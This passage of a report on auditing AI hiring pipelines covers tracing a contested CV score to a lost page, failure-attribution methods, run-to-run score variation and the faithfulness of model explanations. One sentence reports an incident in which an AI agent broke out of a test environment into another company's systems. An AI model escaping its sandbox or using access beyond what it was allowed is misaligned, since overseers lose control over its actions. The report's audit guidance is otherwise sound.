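Giving a bonus to whoever comes first would not reliably correct for this, because the direction of the effect varies. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five other models on rankings of four candidates and found a small effect in the opposite direction, with the first-listed candidate gaining about a tenth of a place. A vendor that uses comparisons therefore has to store the order the model saw. Better still, it can run each pair in both orders, keep both answers, and record a tie if they disagree.

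Models may not declare ties. Castleman and colleagues found that models did not reliably abstain when two candidates were equally qualified. But in Vohra and Ravikiran's experiment, the models tied every set of applications that were identical apart from the name or a detail such as a hobby. The results may differ because Castleman and colleagues reworded their matched CVs. Real CVs are never identical, so a narrow win is weak evidence that one candidate is better.

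### What each form leaves to check

The form that responded best to changes in the CV is not the one that helps a reviewer most.

| Form of judgment | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Shortlist or reject | Only whether they agree |
| Grade from 1 to 5 | Whether the CV fits the written description of that grade, if there is one |
| Score from 0 to 100 | Which side of the cutoff it falls on |
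| Label for each requirement | Each label against the CV |
| Better of two CVs | The choice against both CVs, and the order |
| Ranking of four CVs | The ranking against all four CVs, and the order |

Labels are a better basis for review than an overall score because a reviewer can check them against the CV. If the model has marked SQL as absent, the reviewer can look for it, but nothing in the CV would settle whether a score of 53 should have been 65. A model that misses three-quarters of the gaps is unreliable, but people can find and correct its wrong labels one at a time. The reviewer has to check the "present" labels too, because a missed gap would be marked "present".

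Comparisons between applicants are awkward in a dispute because the reviewer needs other applicants' CVs, which the employer usually can't show to the person complaining, and because the result may depend on who else applied that week. Yuksel and colleagues use a tournament of group rankings without explanations, so a reviewer could confirm that the statistics were done properly but not that any ordering was right.

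A vendor can combine forms. The pipeline in the invented case does this by giving each requirement a score from 0 to 100. I would add a label and a passage to each score, in case the number is hard to interpret.

### Does splitting the judgment lose anything?

Some recruiters will object that rating each criterion separately may miss what a reader of the whole CV would see, such as that a candidate with modest marks everywhere has learned three new fields in five years. Yuksel and colleagues argue similarly for their tournament, which they say captures trade-offs that emerge only when a model compares candidates side by side. They report how closely its rankings matched human experts' rankings, but not whether adding up the criterion ratings would have done worse.

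Research on AI judges gives the objection some support. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based evaluation, notes that splitting up a judgment is not always better. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, shows that much depends on what is split. Models had to decide whether a reference text fully supported an answer, and omissions counted against the answer. On one set of questions, models that checked each claim in the answer separately were 7 to 16 percentage points less accurate than models that judged the answer as a whole. This method could miss omissions because every claim in an incomplete answer could still be correct. When the models split the reference instead and looked for each part of it in the answer, they were 12 to 21 points more accurate than with the holistic judgment.

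In hiring, the vacancy corresponds to the reference. A model that goes through the CV line by line will tend to miss what the CV leaves out, so it should go through the vacancy's requirements and look for each one in the CV. The analogy is loose, because Zhang tested question answering and made the incomplete answers by cutting complete ones in half. On a small sample that Zhang labelled by hand, using a less strict definition of completeness, checking the answer's claims did better than the holistic judgment.

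Separate scores may also be less independent than they look. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), a study of how language learners' essays are marked, a human rater's overall marks correlated better with the averaged marks for logicality (0.76) than the same rater's logicality marks did (0.72). One possible explanation is a halo effect, in which a general impression affects the marks for each aspect. A favourable overall impression of a CV might likewise raise all four of a model's scores. Judging each requirement in a separate call may reduce this effect, and the stored passages help a reviewer detect it. For example, a high mark for automated testing that cites a paragraph about leadership probably reflects a halo effect.

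The best evidence on how to combine the marks comes from studies of human selectors. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies that compared experts' overall judgments with a formula applied to much the same information. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, against 0.28 for the experts, even though the experts often had more information. An overall judgment is therefore not necessarily better because it draws on more information. The experts did worse partly because people change their weights from one candidate to the next. These studies predate language models, which may combine information better or worse than people do.

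Their results favour having a person or model read the evidence and a formula add it up. *Valide und ethische Personalauswahlentscheidungen brauchen transparente Entscheidungsregeln* (2025), a German article on transparent decision rules in hiring, suggests that an overall rating can still be included in the formula or used to adjust the result. The employer would store that rating like any other, with a supporting passage and a reason.

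If the employer in the invented case gave the overall impression a weight of 0.10 and scaled down the other weights, a perfect mark for it would bring the candidate's total only to 58.2, short of the cutoff. A reader who notices the missing SQL experience while forming that impression should correct the SQL score instead.

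## How does a reviewer trace a contested score to the step that caused it?

A reviewer should start from the decision and work backwards, because the last steps are the easiest to check. Checking a weighted sum takes only arithmetic, while judging whether a CV shows SQL experience takes some knowledge of the job. At each step, the reviewer compares the input with the output. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), which presents a method for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, gives a rule for locating the error. If a step received valid inputs and still produced a wrong output, the error began there. If the inputs were already wrong, the error came from an earlier step.

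### The procedure

In the invented case, the candidate scored 53.5, below the cutoff of 60, and got a zero for SQL. The reviewer would trace the score in five steps.

1. Preserve the record. The vendor suspends automatic deletion for run 48213 and copies the event log, the stored prompts and outputs, the original PDF and version 3 of the rubric. It also keeps a copy of the document reader that processed the CV, since an update could replace it within days. Nobody should press a "re-evaluate" button yet, because the new score may overwrite the old one.
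2. Check the cutoff. Version 3 of the rubric was in force on 12 May, with a cutoff of 60, and the hiring manager had approved it eight days earlier. It was the rubric for the right job, and the log contains no exception or override. A total of 53.5 therefore had to lead to a rejection.
3. Recompute the total. The weights match the approved rubric and add up to 1, and 24 + 17.5 + 0 + 12 = 53.5. The arithmetic is correct.
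4. Compare each criterion judgment with the extracted text. The reviewer reads the whole text, because a candidate may describe database work without using the word "SQL", but finds nothing of the kind. The stored prompt contains all of the extracted text, so the model did not miss anything on the way. The passages cited for the other three requirements support their scores.
5. Compare the extracted text with the original file. The PDF has two pages and the extracted text has only one. The second page describes several years of SQL work.

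The document reader lost the page. With the page restored, the model scores SQL at 80 and leaves the other three scores unchanged. The new total is 24 + 17.5 + 20 + 12 = 73.5, well above the cutoff.

The reviewer should complete all five steps even if an early one turns up a mistake. If the software had also used a wrong weight, correcting the weight alone might have produced a plausible total, and the reviewer might have stopped before finding the missing page.

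Nobody noticed the missing text at the time because the document reader reported no error. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites experiments in which agents recovered worst from this kind of failure, when a tool returned plausible but corrupted data without an error code, because they trusted the data. Retrying the SQL judgment didn't help either, because the model's second attempt used the same incomplete text.

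### The decisive error

Two results in this case were wrong, the extracted text and the SQL score, and correcting either would have put the candidate on the shortlist. To choose between them, the reviewer needs a definition of the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides the usual one. It defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn failure into success, with all earlier steps unchanged and later steps following from the correction.

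In this case, that is step 04, the text extraction. The SQL judgment at step 17 was not strictly a mistake, because the model correctly found no SQL in the text it received. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls such steps "downstream carriers". If the vendor corrects only the SQL score, it helps one candidate, but the document reader will keep losing pages.

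The definition was written for tasks that either succeed or fail, so a reviewer in a hiring dispute has to decide what counts as the outcome. If the correct SQL score had been only 20, the candidate would still have been below the cutoff, so the lost page would be decisive for the score but not for the rejection. The reviewer should report both findings, since the candidate may have contested either the score or the rejection.

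*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead places the decisive error at the point where failure becomes inevitable. If a later step is explicitly responsible for catching an earlier mistake and doesn't, the paper attributes the failure to that later step. Suppose the pipeline included a check that the extracted text was complete, and the incomplete CV passed it. Chen and colleagues would attribute the failure to the check, while Zhang and colleagues would still attribute it to the document reader.

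Either choice is reasonable for an engineer, who will want to repair both, but Chen and colleagues' rule is riskier in a dispute between companies. The last check in a hiring pipeline is often a recruiter, so a vendor could use the rule to blame recruiters for almost any error in its software. A reviewer can avoid this problem by naming the step that introduced the error and then listing each later check that missed it.

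### Testing a suspected step

The reviewer has to show that a missing page changed the result, even if it seems a convincing explanation. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a test for this, which replaces one action with a corrected one, keeps the history before it fixed, and runs the system again from that point.

In the invented case, the reviewer would replace the stored text with a corrected version that includes both pages, typed by hand if necessary. The pipeline would then rerun only the steps that the log's "inputs used" field shows relied on the text, directly or indirectly. These are the four criterion judgments, the total and the comparison with the cutoff. Everything else would stay as it was on 12 May, including the model version, settings, prompt template and rubric. If the vendor reran the CV on its newest model instead, nobody could tell whether the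 added page or the new model had changed the score.

| Stored result replaced | Steps rerun | SQL score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Judgments, total, cutoff | 0 | 53.5 |
| SQL score | Total, cutoff | 80 | 73.5 |
| Extracted text | Judgments, total, cutoff | 80 | 73.5 |

The first row is a control. Since a model can score the same text differently between runs, the reviewer should run the old and corrected texts several times each. If SQL scores zero every time without the second page and about 80 every time with it, the page explains the difference.

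The test in the second row needs no model call, so it makes sense to run it first. If even a score of 100 for SQL would not raise the total above the cutoff, the SQL judgment alone did not decide the outcome. Each test should have its own run identifier and a label, so nobody later mistakes it for the original evaluation.

This method works only if the pipeline stored intermediate results that the reviewer can replace. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a system that diagnoses faults in cloud software in four stages. Because each stage is logged, engineers can find the one that failed and replay the work from there with a fix. If a hiring pipeline keeps only the CV and the final score, the reviewer can rerun the whole evaluation but cannot isolate a step.

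### When there is no single cause

Sometimes no single correction changes the decision. Suppose the candidate in the invented case should have scored 20 for SQL instead of 0 and 75 for automated testing instead of 60.

| Correction | Total |
|---|---|
| SQL only | 58.5 |
| Automated testing only | 56.5 |
| Both | 61.5 |

Neither error is decisive under the definition above, but together they kept the candidate off the shortlist. In such cases, *DCFA* (2026), another tracing method, chooses the error whose correction reduces the failure most, which here would be the SQL score, since it accounts for 5 of the 8 missing points. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but the reviewer has to correct both scores to reach the right decision.

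If the candidate instead deserved 60 for SQL and 100 for automated testing, correcting either score alone would be enough to pass the cutoff. The rule would then choose the earlier error, but if the pipeline judged both requirements at the same time, the reviewer should list both errors. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly ranks the suspected steps when a failure has several causes, instead of assuming that only one is responsible.

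Experts often disagree about causes even when they have the full log. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three specialists independently review 289 logs and mark every step they thought had caused the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one example, an analyst blamed an agent for not searching the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the instructions, since people who can mark as many steps as they like will differ more than people who have to choose one.

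A hiring pipeline should produce less of this kind of disagreement, because the employer has fixed the requirements and the formula in advance. Two reviewers will agree that a page is missing, but they may well disagree about whether "maintained the customer database" is evidence of SQL skills. The record should then contain both opinions.

A cause can also lie outside the run. Perhaps an engineer installed a new version of the document reader in early May, before run 48213, without testing it on two-page files. A different decision then would have changed the outcome. The earliest cause a reviewer can find depends on how far back the records go, which is one reason to log software updates and their approvals along with the evaluations.

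### Finding the other affected candidates

The document reader has probably lost pages from other CVs too, and most of those candidates will never complain, because they can't tell that it happened. Once the reviewer has identified the faulty step, the vendor should search for everyone it affected.

The search starts with the version of the document reader, which the log entry for step 04 should record, just as other entries record the model. The vendor can then list every run that used this version, for any vacancy. It should also run the previous version on the same PDF. If that version also loses the page, the fault is older than the update and the search has to include earlier versions.

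Suppose the faulty version processed 3,000 CVs. A short program can compare the number of pages in each PDF with the number in the extracted text, without calling a model. If it finds 140 CVs with missing pages, the pipeline needs to repeat the four criterion judgments only for those, which takes 560 model calls. Rerunning all 3,000 evaluations at 12 calls each would take 36,000 calls, and would also change some scores simply because the model's output varies between runs.

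The vendor should rescore all 140, including those who passed. A candidate shortlisted on half a CV may still have ranked too low to get an interview. The employer then has to decide what to offer the people whose results change.

A page count will not catch every case, because the number of pages would still match if the software dropped a column or a table. The vendor could extract the text again with a different document reader and look for large differences in length. It could also look for symptoms, such as an unusual number of candidates with a zero and the note "none found" on the same requirement. This search may also turn up unrelated faults, which are worth knowing about.

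### How well software can trace failures

All this takes time, so researchers have tried having language models do the tracing. Research on the problem increased in 2025 with three projects, all on general-purpose agents rather than hiring systems.

Zhang and colleagues built the best-known test, Who&When, from 184 annotated failures of 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions, for instance by browsing the web. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per log, identifying the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial answers and settled those by discussion.

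The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, look for the error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. Reading the whole log was best for naming the agent, and was right 53.5% of the time. The exact step was harder to find, and even the best method, reading one step at a time, was right only 14.2% of the time. Averaging the paper's figures for random guessing in the same way gives 11.6%, so the model was barely better than chance at finding the step.

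TRAIL, also from 2025, uses 148 much longer logs from agents that answered questions or repaired software. A model has to find each error and classify it. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the median log length as about 100,000 tokens.

MAST is a list of ways multi-agent systems fail. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that the list has 14 failure modes, drawn from more than 1,600 logs, and that poor coordination and poor system design do as much harm as errors by individual models. The lost page fits this pattern, because the model did its part correctly but the system had no check on the document reader. MAST is most useful as a checklist. It classifies whole runs, as In and colleagues note, so it can't test whether a method finds the right step.

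Results on Who&When have improved a great deal since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in 52.7% of cases. The old method of reading the log all at once reached only 17.9% with the same newer model, so the gain is not an artefact of the two headline figures being different kinds of average.

DeFA works much like the procedure described earlier. A model first maps which steps used which results, then looks for suspicious steps and follows their effects to the final answer. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the system gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly selected step 16, since the table itself was right. When Deng and colleagues ran the final stage with the same suspicious steps but without the links between steps, accuracy fell to 40.2%.

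Long logs are still a serious problem. DeFA found the right step in 45.8% of logs with 11 to 32 steps, but only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. A hiring evaluation with about 30 events would be near the top of the first range, so such a tool might be wrong about half the time or more. Deng and colleagues also report 80.3% accuracy on part of a newer test, Who&When Pro. That test is easier because its creators inserted the errors deliberately and its logs average only 7.5 steps. Even the simpler method of reading the whole log at once scores 69.7% on it.

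A human reviewer may only need to know roughly which step caused the error. DeFA came within three steps of the right one in 71.7% of the Who&When cases, though reading the whole log at once did almost as well, at 68.5%. Both figures make the methods look more precise than they are, because about two-thirds of the logs have ten steps or fewer.

On TRAIL, Raj and colleagues found that models tended to settle on a plausible cause early and leave much of the log unread. They therefore prompted the model over several turns to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not examined. This raised the best joint accuracy, which counts an answer as correct only if both the location and the type of error are right, from 0.143 to 0.207. The same prompts worsened results on short logs, where there was little left to read and the model sometimes abandoned a correct answer. Taking a majority vote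 among four separate attempts did not help on TRAIL.

People also need to read the record several times. Raj and colleagues describe the investigation of a 2026 incident in which an agent running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators went through more than 70,000 messages and files, and on each pass they found evidence they had missed before.

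According to In and colleagues, the low scores have more to do with the tests than with the models, because Who&When accepts only one answer where experts would accept several. When they instead compared models' rankings of suspicious steps with their specialists' rankings, the models did far better than chance. The criticism is fair, but it explains only part of the problem, because the best single model still scored only about 0.44 on their longer logs, where 1 is a perfect match and random guessing scores 0.13.

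### Better logs make tracing easier

The contents of the log seem to matter at least as much as the tracing method. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with complete records, including what each agent received and produced. A model found the decisive step 30% of the time with the full records, but only 17% of the time without the inputs and the description of the system. Letting it rerun the system from suspected steps raised accuracy from 30% to 33%. A rerun can rule out a wrongly suspected step, but it can't help if the model never suspected the right one.

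In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia report a much larger effect. They built software that records where each piece of content came from whenever an agent system moves it. They then inserted faults into 120 runs and followed the recorded links backwards, which located the right step 98.3% of the time. With two ordinary kinds of log, the right step was found 10.8% and 16.7% of the time. When they removed the links between pieces of content, their method's accuracy fell to 48.3%. They chose the faults themselves and designed the records to expose such faults, so a vendor should expect less than 98.3% in practice. But recording the links clearly works better than asking a model to guess them afterwards.

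Many existing logs lack even simpler information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examined three public collections of agent runs made for security research. Of the 7,953 runs, 8 contained explicit approvals and none had real timestamps, though the logs did preserve the order of the steps.

These are research collections, so they don't show what hiring vendors record. Approvals are missing from the largest collection because the user gives one instruction and the agent then works alone, so nobody has a chance to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues also checked a fourth collection, whose rules require agents to ask before making changes, and found that users had given permission before a change in 52.5% of its 1,980 runs. An approval field in a hiring log will likewise stay empty if recruiters can edit the rubric without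 asking anyone.

A reviewer in a hiring dispute needs more than the order of the steps, because some relevant events, such as a change to the cutoff, happen outside the run. Kekatos and colleagues recommend recording 12 fields for each event, including a timestamp, an approval identifier, and the state of the system before and after. From the before and after states, a reviewer could see that a recruiter had raised the cutoff from 50 to 60, and that a candidate with 53.5 would have passed the day before.

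## Does running the evaluation again show whether the score was wrong?

Running the evaluation again is the easiest response when a candidate disputes a score, but the result is hard to interpret. A language model can give the same CV different scores on different days, and it can also make the same mistake every time.

### Replay and rerun

A replay reads back the original run's stored outputs without calling the model, while a rerun calls the model again on the stored inputs.

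| | Replay | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | What the model returned on 12 May, and whether the total follows from it | What the pipeline returns now |
| What it leaves open | Whether the model's judgment was right, or would be the same again | What happened on 12 May |
| After the provider withdraws the model | Still works | Impossible |

In the invented case, a replay would put the four stored criterion scores through the same version of the scoring software and get 53.5 again. If it gave a different total, the log would be missing something that affected the total.

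*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a recorder for AI agents with a replay mode that feeds the recorded responses back to the agent's code and stops with an error if the code departs from the record. Running an agent again, by contrast, is "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

A replay needs well-organised intermediate results. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), on agents that develop trading strategies, tested 44 run records in three forms. When the records were organised by stage and linked, the saved model output was enough to reconstruct the decision in all 44 runs. Reconstruction failed in every run when the same files were unorganised or when only the final files were available.

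A reviewer should ask what a vendor means by "replay", because some software uses the word for a rerun. LangChain warns that a replay in LangGraph, its toolkit for building agents, repeats every step after the chosen starting point, including model calls and requests to other systems, and may give different results. If one of those steps emails a rejection to the candidate, the replay could send it again, so reruns belong in a separate test environment.

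### Why a second run can differ

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and normally picks one at random, favoring the more likely ones. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, which removes this source of variation. But some models don't offer that setting. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which accept only the default temperature when their reasoning is switched on. OpenAI's interface didn't let the researchers set a random seed either.

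Even at temperature 0, the answer can change because computers round numbers, which makes a total depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The same effect occurs inside a model, although the differences are far smaller.

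The order changes because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the chips divide up their sums differently depending on the batch size. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, as concluding that nearly all model services give varying answers mainly because their load varies. A candidate's score can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was.

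The rounding differences rarely matter unless two tokens are almost equally likely. Then they can change which token the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests alone and on a busy server. Typically the first few hundred tokens matched, but after the first difference the two texts soon had little in common. If a model describes the evidence before giving a score, one changed word early on could lead to a different score.

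*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that answers can change even without batching, when a server handles one request at a time, because it may reuse saved calculations for the opening of a prompt. This could easily happen in hiring, where every prompt for a vacancy may open with the same instructions and rubric. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* reports that the output can also depend on how many chips share the model.

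*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against forcing models to be deterministic, cites experiments in which accuracy on the same test changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0.

### Making the model repeatable

Engineers can remove the batching effect by making the chips add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, but this slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% in Thinking Machines Lab's first version and about 34% on average in SGLang, a widely used program for running models. In LMSYS's tests, one prompt produced three or four different outputs over 50 trials in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. vLLM, a similar program, also has a deterministic mode.

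Newer methods reduce the slowdown caused by making answers repeatable. Gond and colleagues found that a single request needing a repeatable answer could slow down all the others in its batch, cutting the server's output by more than half. Their method generates text at full speed and then checks only the requests that need repeatable answers. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast calculations but pads every batch to the same size when generating text. This produced 15% to 324% more output than the older fix.

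A hiring vendor can use these methods only if it runs the model itself or its provider offers them. Zhao and colleagues guarantee the same answer only on the same hardware and software, so the vendor would also have to preserve both. The mode also has to be on during the original evaluation. If the vendor switches it on after a complaint, it will get a repeatable answer that may differ from the one the candidate received.

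Storing the model's output proves what it returned on 12 May with far fewer resources than a deterministic rerun. A deterministic mode is more useful for testing a suspected step, because if the vendor restores a missing page and the score changes, the change can't be due to chance.

### When the model or the web has changed

A rerun also requires the original model, which may no longer be available. OpenAI plans to shut down the original GPT-5 models on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Its standard service will then reject requests for them, although some customers may be able to pay for continued access. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced the January shutdowns only three months ahead. A vendor with open complaints should run any tests it needs before the model is shut down.

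A newer model is a poor substitute for the original in a rerun because it may mark by a different standard. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) compared three OpenAI models on the same CVs, and their final judgments differed on 39% of them. GPT-5.1 gave higher average marks than its successor, GPT-5.2.

If the pipeline used a web search, the reviewer should supply the stored results in the rerun instead of searching again. This isn't always possible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that some documents are too large, sensitive or changeable to store in full, and recommends distinguishing evidence that somebody withheld from evidence that the system never captured. In either case, the rerun lacks the original inputs, and the reviewer should state this in the report.

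### How much hiring scores vary

Ul Haq and colleagues scored 572 real CVs seven times each, against job descriptions in 11 occupations. They tested the two OpenAI models and two "decision models", JEV and Laya, which choose among fixed answers without writing text. All four used the same rubric and weights.

| Model | Standard deviation of a CV's score | Changed labels | Changes to the top five |
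|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 4.11 points | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.43 points | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.50 points | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A label here is "fit" or "not fit", with a cutoff of 50 out of 100. It counts as changed if it differs from the CV's most common label. The last column gives the average share of the five candidates with the highest mean scores who dropped out of the top five in a single run.

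The label figures look reassuring because they are averages over many CVs that were never close to the cutoff. When the researchers moved the cutoff, labels changed most often where many scores lay near it. The shortlists were much less stable than the labels, partly because the OpenAI models produced many ties.

Because of this variation, a reviewer investigating a discrimination complaint can't prove bias by changing the name on a CV and running it once more. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or a demographic detail, GPT-6 Luna dropped between 24.5% and 50% of the top five, but running the same CVs again without edits also changed 29.6% of the top five. To test for bias, the reviewer would have to run both versions many times and compare the averages.

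### The Privacy International test

Privacy International, a campaign group, tested two commercial hiring products, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026 and published the results in July. According to its *Technical Annex*, the researchers signed up for free trials as an employer and posted ten identical advertisements for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. A staff member then sent the same CV to all ten advertisements for one role, and a colleague did the same for the other role. They repeated the test with CVs written by ChatGPT.

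Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* reports these ranges for identical applications:

| Test | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Talenteria, legal officer CV | 5.5 out of 10 | 7.23 out of 10 |
| Talenteria, technologist CV | 1.9 out of 10 | 3.3 out of 10 |
| Talenteria, legal officer video interview | 4.9 out of 10 | 6.0 out of 10 |
| Manatal, ChatGPT's technologist CV | 55% | 78% |

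Manatal was steadier with the technologist's own CV, giving it 28% in eight of ten attempts.

The researchers then set Talenteria to reject anyone scoring below 6. All the technologist applications scored below 6, but the software rejected only two, both with a score of 2.83. It did not reject others with the same score. Among the legal officer applications, it left three unsorted, two with scores below 6 and one with a 7.

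Variation between model runs can't explain the second problem, in which the software treated equal scores differently, because comparing 2.83 with 6 requires no judgment. The fault was probably in the code that sorts the candidates. Rerunning the model would not have found it, but an event log that recorded the cutoff comparison might have.

The interview result is weaker evidence than the CV results because the interviews were not quite identical. The candidates read from a script, but the AI interviewer made up different follow-up questions, and the candidates always replied that they would have to get back to it. In some sessions the interviewer also repeated a question or fell silent. Some of the difference in scores may therefore reflect what the interviewer did.

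In Privacy International's *Response from Talenteria*, the company says its product supports recruiters and should not be the sole basis for a rejection. It acknowledges that AI scores may vary, but says qualified people also weigh the same CV differently. It has since moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to the GPT-5 family, changed its scoring logic and let recruiters override the match score, and it releases a new version about once a month. It says it can't comment conclusively on the old results without the underlying data and settings. Manatal didn't reply.

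Talenteria's objection about the free trial is reasonable. The researchers had no onboarding, used two people's CVs, and tested versions that customers may no longer use. The results show that these products could give identical applications different scores, but not how often this happens to paying customers. The researchers also could not tell whether the variation came from the text extraction, the model or the scoring software.

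If a monthly release changes the scoring while a vacancy is open, people who applied in May may face different standards from those who applied in June. An employer can avoid this by keeping one version for the whole vacancy or rescoring everybody after an update.

### How to read repeated runs

Suppose a reviewer reruns a disputed evaluation ten times and three of the scores fall below the cutoff. The observed failure rate is 30%, but ten runs are a small sample. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

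(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. The candidate might pass nearly every time or fail more than half the time.

| Runs | Below the cutoff | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% to 28% |
| 10 | 3 | 11% to 60% |
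| 100 | 30 | 22% to 40% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 27% to 33% |

If a vendor reruns a contested evaluation once or twice and gets the same decision, that is very weak evidence that the pipeline decides consistently. A pipeline that rejects this candidate a quarter of the time could still pass them in ten reruns out of ten.

More runs are affordable. Ul Haq and colleagues paid $0.79 per thousand calls for GPT-6 Luna and $9.65 for GPT-6.1 Sol. At those prices, 100 reruns of a 12-call pipeline would cost about $1 with Luna or $12 with Sol.

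The reviewer should also look at the scores themselves, because a 59 and a 20 both fail if the cutoff is 60. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 4, ten runs are enough to estimate the average to within about 3 points. That is precise enough to show that a candidate who averages 45 belongs below the cutoff, but not precise enough for one who averages 59.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and the failure rate stays constant. Ten runs in the same minute may share the same server load, or the software may return a saved answer, so it is better to spread them over several days.

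### Why a stable score can still be wrong

Repeated runs measure how consistent a pipeline is. In the invented case, every rerun would use the same stored text, which is missing a page, so a thousand reruns would probably give a very narrow interval around the wrong score.

A model can also give consistent scores and still be bad at the job. Laya gave each CV the same score in all seven runs, but in a separate test with known answers it was barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones. Its rankings also changed easily with irrelevant details, and adding a single line, such as a name, typically moved a candidate down a place or two.

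Webster (2025) audited eight AI platforms in *Fairness Is Not Enough* and found that several looked relatively unbiased but couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant. These platforms gave stable results because they weren't really evaluating the candidates.

In Privacy International's test, ChatGPT's CV for the technologist got 4.57 from Talenteria every time but one, when it got 4.4. The human-written CV got lower and more variable scores, even though ChatGPT's version had a placeholder in square brackets where the degree should have been.

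If the scores vary when the evaluation is run again, the original may still have been right. The only way to tell is to check it against the evidence in the CV.

### When a score straddles the cutoff

Some candidates will pass in one run and fail in the next even when every input is correct. Giving another try to people who complain is unfair to equally good candidates who accepted their rejection, because each extra run is another chance to pass. A candidate with a 30% chance of passing each time has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

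A fairer rule applies to everyone near the cutoff and is set before any applications arrive. For example, the pipeline could score each of these candidates nine times and use the average. If single scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points, a candidate whose true average is 62 has a 31% chance of falling below a cutoff of 60 in one run. With the average of nine runs, the chance is about 7%. A candidate whose true average is 58 also becomes less likely to pass by luck.

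If the pipeline shortlists five candidates instead of using a cutoff score, rescoring only the complainant isn't enough. The other candidates' scores were also partly luck, so the pipeline should rescore the whole group.

Averaging the scores from repeated runs reduces random variation but not errors common to every run, and it doesn't make a one-point difference meaningful. Castleman and colleagues found that models were worst at choosing the better CV when the two were similar, as they usually are near a cutoff. An employer should not reject a candidate near the cutoff on the score alone. It could ask for a work sample, or have a recruiter read the CV without seeing the score.

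If neither is possible, it is usually better at an early stage to let the candidate through, because a mistaken rejection may deprive them of the job, while a mistaken pass takes some of the employer's time. This argument is weaker when places are limited, because letting one borderline candidate through may exclude another. In that case, drawing lots among the borderline candidates would be more honest than ranking them by tenths of a point.

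## Do the model's stated reasons show why it gave the score?

Many pipelines ask the model to explain each score, but the explanation may not give the actual cause. At best, it covers what happened in the model's own step. In the invented case, the model wrote that the CV showed no SQL experience, but it could not mention the lost page because it never received that page.

Often it doesn't cover even that. A record can hold three things that people loosely call "reasons".

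| Item | What it is | Example for the SQL score |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Text the model writes for a reader along with its answer | "No evidence of SQL or database work" |
| Reasoning text | Working that some models generate before they answer, also known as a chain of thought | Several paragraphs that go through the CV job by job |
| Tested cause | A change somebody made to the input, and what then happened to the score | With the second page restored, the score rises from 0 to 80 |

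The model generates the rationale and the reasoning text, just as it generates the score, and they may be wrong in the same ways. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two faults in explanations. An incomplete explanation omits something that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites something that did not affect it.

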